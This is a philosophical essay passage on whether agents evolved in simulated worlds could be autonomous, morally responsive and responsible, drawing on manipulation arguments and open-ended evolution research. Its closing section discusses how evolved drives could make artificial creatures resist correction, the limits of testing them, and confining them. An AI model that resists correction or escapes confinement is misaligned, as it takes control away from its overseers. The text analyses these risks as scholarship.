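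Studies of evolved agents seem rarely to test what an individual agent responds to when it helps. Clune and colleagues came close in Avida, where programs stopped helping relatives that lacked the gene for helping. But that change happened in an evolving population over generations, so it shows which kind of help spreads, not what an individual helper was responding to.

A new environment can reveal differences that the old one hid, as the distressed stranger did for the network with two weights. The most informative change would keep the morally relevant facts the same and alter the cues that indicate them. Suppose neighbours in need had always shown a red light, but in the new arena they move slowly instead. An agent that follows red lights will bring food to a red lamp while a slow neighbour starves beside it. An agent with some grasp of need should make the same mistake at first, then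 notice that the lamp never eats and the slow neighbour is getting weaker.

An agent may misread distress in an unfamiliar place, as people do, so the designer has to allow time for it to correct the mistake. An agent with fixed weights will never correct it, which is a reason to doubt that such agents respond to need at all.

Researchers have moved evolved agents into new surroundings, though usually for purposes other than telling moral agents from well-adapted ones. When Floreano and colleagues moved their controllers into physical robots, food, poison and lights kept the same meanings. Agents evolved with NEAT faced a harder test in increasingly dangerous survival scenarios, but they also misjudged the risks, so their worse conduct may reflect confusion as much as indifference.

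The designer can also examine the evolved program directly. Gudmunsen notes that a program in a system like Avida is a sequence of instructions from a known list, so the designer can isolate an individual program and work out what each part does. In a richer simulated world, she would have to interpret the parts, but she would have a complete record of how they evolved and could run psychological experiments at great speed. He suggests finding and extracting the parts that respond to moral reasons, to make a "moral module". A second program would translate real situations into terms the module could process, and a language model might put the module's responses into words. He admits that this is speculative, and nobody seems to have done it.

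Inspecting an agent's internal states is most useful for Sober and Wilson's question. If the designer finds one state that tracks a neighbour's need and another that tracks expected repayment, she can alter each in turn. If the agent stops helping when she suppresses its expectation of repayment, it was helping as a means to an end. It comes closer to psychological altruism if it keeps helping until she suppresses its sense of the neighbour's need.

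Finding a state that represents harm would not be enough to show that an agent is moral. Winfield's rescue robot had one, but he called it an ethical zombie. Korsgaard would want the designer to find a process that can evaluate the agent's own motives and sometimes overrule them. Véliz would want evidence of feeling, which no altered state or changed behaviour would obviously provide.

Gudmunsen also points out that a more complex simulated world is more likely to produce capacities like a chimpanzee's, but makes them harder to identify. The designer can fully inspect a Lausanne robot's tiny network, but it contains nothing that could represent another robot's good.

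## Does an evolved origin make an agent autonomous?

Even if a richer simulated world produced creatures that understood one another's needs, Gudmunsen would still ask whether they had the control over their actions that responsibility requires. He argues that machines generally lack this control because of how they came to exist, and that evolution could give it to them.

He calls this control "autonomy", meaning self-government. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any machine that works without a person operating it. A self-driving car is autonomous in their sense, but it doesn't choose where to go or decide for itself to obey the speed limit.

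### The argument from design

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä hold that a robot could have every ability a moral agent needs and still not be responsible, because engineers gave it its character. They compare this to manipulation, as when somebody implants values in another person. Gudmunsen thinks they are right about existing machines but not about all possible ones. His own argument has roughly these steps:

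1. An agent can be responsible for its actions only if it is autonomous.
2. Autonomy depends partly on an agent's history, and not only on its present abilities.
3. An agent is not autonomous if other agents are the source of most of what it does.
4. The designer of a machine is normally the source of most of what it does, because she gives it a function and shapes it to perform that function.
5. The sources of most human actions are people's own decisions and, behind those, forces such as evolution, which is not an agent.
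6. An artificial agent that evolved without a designer steering it would have a similar history, so it could be autonomous.

The conclusion says "could" because the agent would also need abilities such as weighing reasons and foreseeing consequences.

Step 2 rests on stories about manipulation. In one by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work, while her colleague Beth enjoys a more varied life. The dean fails to persuade Beth to work harder and turns to scientists, who rewrite her values to match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of doing so. Many readers feel that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they now have the same psychology, the difference must lie in their pasts.

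The scientists overwrote values that Beth already had, but a newly built machine has none. Two other stories are closer to design. In Derk Pereboom's, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and he later kills somebody, as they intended. Pereboom thinks it makes no difference whether they intervene forty years or a few seconds before the killing. In Mele's, Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom. She knows enough about the world and its laws to predict that the resulting man, Ernie, will calmly decide thirty years later to do what she wants. Gudmunsen uses a version in which she plans everything Ernie ever does. He thinks that Ernie and Plum are not autonomous, and that most engineers are similarly related to their machines.

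Steps 3 to 5 depend on what counts as the source of an action, since parents, friends and advertisers all influence what people do. Gudmunsen adapts an account by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the source as the earlier factor whose presence or absence most reliably matches that of the action across a range of circumstances. People usually do what they decide to do, whether that is going home or staying, so the decision is normally the source. A friend's suggestion is less reliably connected to what they do. Diana's connection to Ernie's actions is unusually strong, because she would have built him differently if different circumstances had required it.

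Gudmunsen adds that only another agent can undermine autonomy in this way. Otherwise a pothole might excuse a distracted driver who crashes. The other agent need not intend the effect, so an engineer can undermine a machine's autonomy by accident, but only if she is the source of a large share of its conduct. Parents may be the source of some of a child's habits and still leave the child generally able to act for herself, although indoctrination from birth probably would not.

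### What existing systems lack

Gudmunsen argues that a machine-learning system fails the test because an engineer determines how it can learn, what counts as success and which examples it learns from. His talk on the same theme, *Can Artificial Agents Be Independent Enough to Be Moral Agents?*, describes this as a lack of independence. A system that learns right and wrong from human verdicts also defers to the people who gave them. Gudmunsen expects machine-learning methods with an evolutionary component to usually fail too, because the designer has more influence than evolution does.

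The Avida programs that evolved to help their kin involved less human input, but he thinks the researchers' influence is still too strong. They made helping similar programs a possible mutation because they wanted to test its effect. They also kept the world simple enough for the population to settle into a state that let them answer their question. In another Avida experiment, programs evolved to perform a complex logical operation by combining simpler abilities, some of which made them less competitive until the last one was in place. The result was striking, but the researchers had decided which problems would bring rewards.

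Gudmunsen proposes a different simulated world, whose environment would need recurring changes, such as shifts in temperature or moving land, so that no way of life stayed the best for long. Its physics would also need to be detailed to roughly the level of living cells. Avida's programs can only acquire instructions from a fixed list, but organisms made of simulated cells could in theory evolve an eye or something like a brain without a programmer listing its parts.

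He also wants the designer to influence this world as little as possible. She would automate the creation of the environments and the first simple organisms, then choose among the results at random. If she generated 10,000 worlds and picked the one most likely to produce brains, she might already be undermining the autonomy of its inhabitants. He compares designers to gods and advises them not to intervene.

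Gudmunsen argues that picking a machine's desires at random from a list would not avoid this problem, because whoever wrote the list would still have too much influence. He also doubts that generating the desires themselves at random would produce a coherent agent. Natural selection has an advantage because it can discard the incoherent agents without anyone deciding what the others should want.

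### Open-ended evolution in 2026

Biologists and computer scientists call this kind of process open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the ongoing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. The cake game is not open-ended, because nothing further happens once everyone claims half.

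Novelty can also be more or less radical. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) adopts a distinction between variation within a model, innovation that changes the model, and changes to the more general framework behind it. The Lausanne robots varied within a model when they evolved new values for their thirty weights. A robot that developed a sense its simulator could not represent would presumably count as a more radical innovation, but the experiment did not allow this.

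In the early 2000s, the philosopher Mark Bedau wrote in *The scientific and philosophical scope of artificial life* that nobody had yet created a system with continual open-ended evolution. He wanted one partly to settle a dispute about whether life would turn out similarly if its history ran again. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought any replay would take a radically different path. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought complex senses are so useful that they would almost inevitably evolve, and then so would intelligent creatures with language. Bedau considered armchair predictions about such experiments highly unreliable, so he thought researchers would have to build the system and run it many times.

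Two decades later, researchers still disagree about what they are trying to build. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) reports that open-ended learning has no rigorous definition and offers one, roughly that an agent can keep improving only if the rate at which it acquires useful information does not fall to zero. The Lenia study raises a problem for any measure chosen in advance, since truly open-ended behaviour would move beyond it.

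Some recent work uses agents built on language models. *TerraLingua* (2026) places them in a simulated ecology without setting their objectives. They may produce a great deal of novelty, but they bring human language and attitudes with them, so they are poor candidates for the kind of independence Gudmunsen wants. Other work, such as *Hash Chemistry* (2026), studies minimal models of how complexity grows through evolution. None of this work seems close to a world with its own cell-level physics and creatures as capable as chimpanzees. Gudmunsen was probably too optimistic when he wrote in 2023 that current technology could evolve such autonomous, morally responsive organisms, though he acknowledged that it would take a great deal of computing power.

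### Blind causes and purposeful ones

If someone did build such a world, no one like Diana would have designed its creatures, but it is doubtful that this would make them any freer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible for actions whose motives they identify with, however they came by those motives. He wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On this view Beth and Ernie are both responsible, and an engineer could build a responsible machine without evolving it.

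Gary Watson argued for a similar conclusion by comparing purposeful causes with natural ones. If a person loses her freedom when someone else's plan determines what she does, she should also lose it when natural causes determine what she does just as firmly. Anyone who thinks that people can be free when natural causes determine their actions then has to accept that a designed agent can be free as well.

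The drawback is that Beth then counts as acting freely the moment the scientists have finished with her. Martin Fischer avoids this by treating design differently from manipulation. He thinks manipulation can make an adult act on a way of reasoning that is not his own. But if neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, the resulting way of reasoning is, in Fischer's view, Plum's own, and he can be responsible for using it.

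Fischer's position seems the most plausible for machines, because a new machine has no earlier character for its designer to override. It also explains why Beth's history matters without implying that every designed agent lacks autonomy.

Gudmunsen's argument depends on a difference between purposeful causes and blind ones. In another of Mele's examples, Beth walks through a strange electrical field that changes her values exactly as the scientists did. Mele thinks she has lost her autonomy in this case too. Gudmunsen disagrees, because no agent caused the change. He compares Beth with someone born in Nazi Germany, whose birthplace shaped the situations they faced but does not excuse what they did. The comparison is weak, because the circumstances of a person's birth help to form their first values, whereas the field destroys values Beth already has. She loses the same things in the field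 as in the laboratory, and the cases differ only in that she can blame someone for what happened in the laboratory.

His test also makes most animals autonomous, since most of their actions come from evolved drives. A wasp may therefore meet the historical condition as well as a person does. No other agent controls the wasp, but that does not give it the ability to reconsider what it does. An evolved history seems to be evidence that nobody else directs an agent's conduct, which matters for deciding whom to blame, but not that the agent can govern itself.

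Simulated worlds make the historical condition look stranger still. A computer usually generates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, so running the same program with the same seed will normally produce exactly the same result. Suppose a designer picks a seed at random, never interferes, and ends up with a creature that shares food with strangers. On Gudmunsen's account it could be autonomous. She then deletes the world and runs it again from the same seed because she wants that creature back. Every mutation, birth and death happens as before, and an identical creature appears. But this time she knew what would result and would have picked another seed if she had wanted something else. She is now in Diana's position, so the second creature should fail the historical condition, even though the first one met it.

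He could accept this, as he accepts that Ernie might have the same abilities as a man with ordinary parents. History does make some identical things different, such as a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery, but that is because a banknote's value depends on who issued it. Autonomy is supposed to be a kind of control, and both creatures have exactly the same control over what they do.

Gudmunsen later argues in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, though some theories constrain the designer much more than others. If that is right, evolution is at most one route to a responsible machine, and it remains the most promising one only for people who share his stricter view of an agent's history.

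### Where steering begins

Even people who accept that view need to know how much influence is too much. The Lausanne experiments show that the answer can vary between parts of a robot's conduct. The researchers' choices determined whether the lights were honest, so those choices look like the source of the robots' honesty. But none of their choices explains why some populations of clones used the lights to mark food and others to mark poison.

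The same test gives an awkward result for ordinary machine learning. In the two-weight network, training ensured that the agent helped distressed villagers but left its treatment of distressed strangers to chance. The engineer is therefore not a reliable source of how it treats strangers, so the network comes closest to autonomy in the behaviour she failed to teach it.

Gudmunsen can answer that the engineer chose the machine's inputs and possible actions, so every detail of what it does traces back to her. But a child's actions also trace back to her parents' decision to conceive her, and Gudmunsen denies that this undermines the child's autonomy, because the decision is too weakly connected to any particular action. He would have to apply the same standard to the engineer. If she cannot predict what her machine will do, it might then be more autonomous than he allows.

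Choosing the physics of a simulated world seems to be a mild form of steering. He says that human beings could be autonomous even if God had designed the laws of nature. A designer who chooses simulated laws without knowing what will evolve under them is in a position similar to God's in this example. Her influence grows as she learns which laws produce which creatures. If she had tried thousands of combinations, she could hardly deny steering the result by saying that she only chose the physics.

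The point at which a designer stops an evolutionary run can affect the result as much as how the run starts. Stopping Mitri and colleagues' run early, before the robots evolved to withhold information, would have produced much more informative robots than letting it continue, even with no change inside the simulation.

A designer who stops a run, or keeps one population and discards the rest, is not necessarily the source of what the survivors do. If an employer hires the one honest applicant out of a hundred, her choice explains why an honest person works in the office, but she did not make him honest. It is different if the designer copies the creatures she likes, lets the copies mutate and chooses again, because that is breeding. Gudmunsen suggests that people designed dogs this way, though he considers it a borderline case. His argument therefore seems compatible with a single choice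 at the end of a run but not with repeated choices, which affects anyone who tries to improve evolved agents by selecting the best of each generation.

### Leaving the sealed world

A creature that evolved under these conditions would know only its own world. Gudmunsen imagines artificial chimpanzees that can treat the theft of an unfamiliar resource like the theft of a familiar one, punish repeat offenders and show shame. Some of this behaviour might carry over to human life, because any creature that has to find energy, avoid injury and rely on others faces problems that people would recognise.

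Other human interests would have no counterpart. In a world where every wound healed at once, a creature would not learn that an injury can ruin someone's life. A world without language would have no promises in the ordinary sense, and a creature that never aged would have no occasion to learn what old people need.

The program that translates real situations for his proposed "moral module" would have to bridge this gap. Suppose a nurse wants to know whether she may read an unconscious patient's diary to find out which treatment he would want. The creature's world contains food, rivals and trails, but no writing. Reading the diary looks like theft if the translator represents it as another creature's food, but harmless if the translator represents it as a trail that anyone may follow. The module's response would depend on how the translator represented the diary, so the people who built the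 translator would have settled the moral question without noticing.

Gudmunsen recognises that the translator could introduce bias or undermine the module's autonomy. He also considers letting a language model feed its conclusions back to the evolved creature as new reasons, or using the module as a kind of conscience for an agent that already uses language. Human language would bring in human assumptions, but he answers that people are autonomous even though they didn't invent their own language either.

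This is a fair reply about autonomy, but it helps less with his hope of gaining a non-human viewpoint, because it would be hard to tell whether an unexpected answer came from the evolved creature, the translator or the human writing used to train the language model. Researchers could replace the evolved part with a random one and see whether the answers changed, but a change would show only that the evolved part had some influence, not that it understood the question.

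### Autonomy and safety

By refusing to intervene, the designer also refuses to make sure that the creatures turn out well. Gudmunsen describes several ways to improve the odds of getting a capable moral agent, but each gives the designer more influence over the result.

| What the designer does | Risk to autonomy on his account | What she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses worlds at random and never intervenes | Lowest | No particular morality, and perhaps no minds |
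| Selects environments like those of early humans | Somewhat higher, though he thinks it acceptable | Better odds of concepts, by an unknown amount |
| Gives the first organisms an ability to represent things | Higher | Better odds of emotions and social understanding |
| Rewards the conduct she wants | High enough to undermine it | That conduct, at least in familiar situations |

He is fairly relaxed about the first row because he expects complex evolving worlds to converge on cooperation. The evidence for that is mixed, and even a cooperative population might be dangerous to people. Its members would have evolved to cooperate with one another in a world without humans, where none of their ancestors could have gained by helping a person or lost by harming one.

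Testing the creatures afterwards can partly substitute for steering them. Suppose the designer runs 59 worlds at random and the creatures from every one pass her tests. If 5 per cent or more of such worlds produced failures, the chance of seeing none would be less than 5 per cent, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, she would need about 30,000 worlds without a failure, each complex enough to evolve minds. Even then, she would know only how the creatures behave under test.

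Open-ended evolution makes these assurances less durable, because almost nothing stays fixed in the world Gudmunsen wants. Cooperation might persist as bodies and habits changed, but the designer could not rely on earlier tests of creatures that were still evolving. Bedau raised a similar concern that new forms of life in general might have ecological effects that nobody anticipated or could control.

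A creature's evolved drives could also make it harder to correct. Gudmunsen thinks such drives protect autonomy because a manipulator has to overcome them as well as the agent's own reasoning. People, for example, still like sugar and salt after someone gives them a reason to eat less of either. A designer who wanted to remove a harmful disposition would face the same resistance.

She could instead limit what the creature can do and leave its character alone. By Gudmunsen's standard, a prisoner in chains is still a moral agent, so confinement need not undermine autonomy. A creature that stays inside its simulation and only answers questions can do much less damage than one with a body, though people might still act on its bad advice.

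Confinement may wrong the creature, however, if it has interests of its own. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue that people who create artificial life may have special obligations to it, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet, partly because they control it. This creates a difficulty for a designer who never intervenes, since she would be watching her creatures starve when she could feed them. Gudmunsen mentions causing an extinction whenever the population settles down as one way to keep evolution going. If the creatures could suffer, a designer who did this would be causing their suffering deliberately. In either case, wanting them to be independent would not excuse her, just as it would not excuse a parent who treated her children this way.

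The creature's autonomy would not free the person who released it from responsibility for doing so. Deery and Nahmias allow that two agents can share responsibility for an action when each is equally its source, but she would be answerable even if she were not a source of what the creature did next. Someone who lets a dog of unknown temperament into a playground is at fault if it bites a child, even if she took care not to train it.
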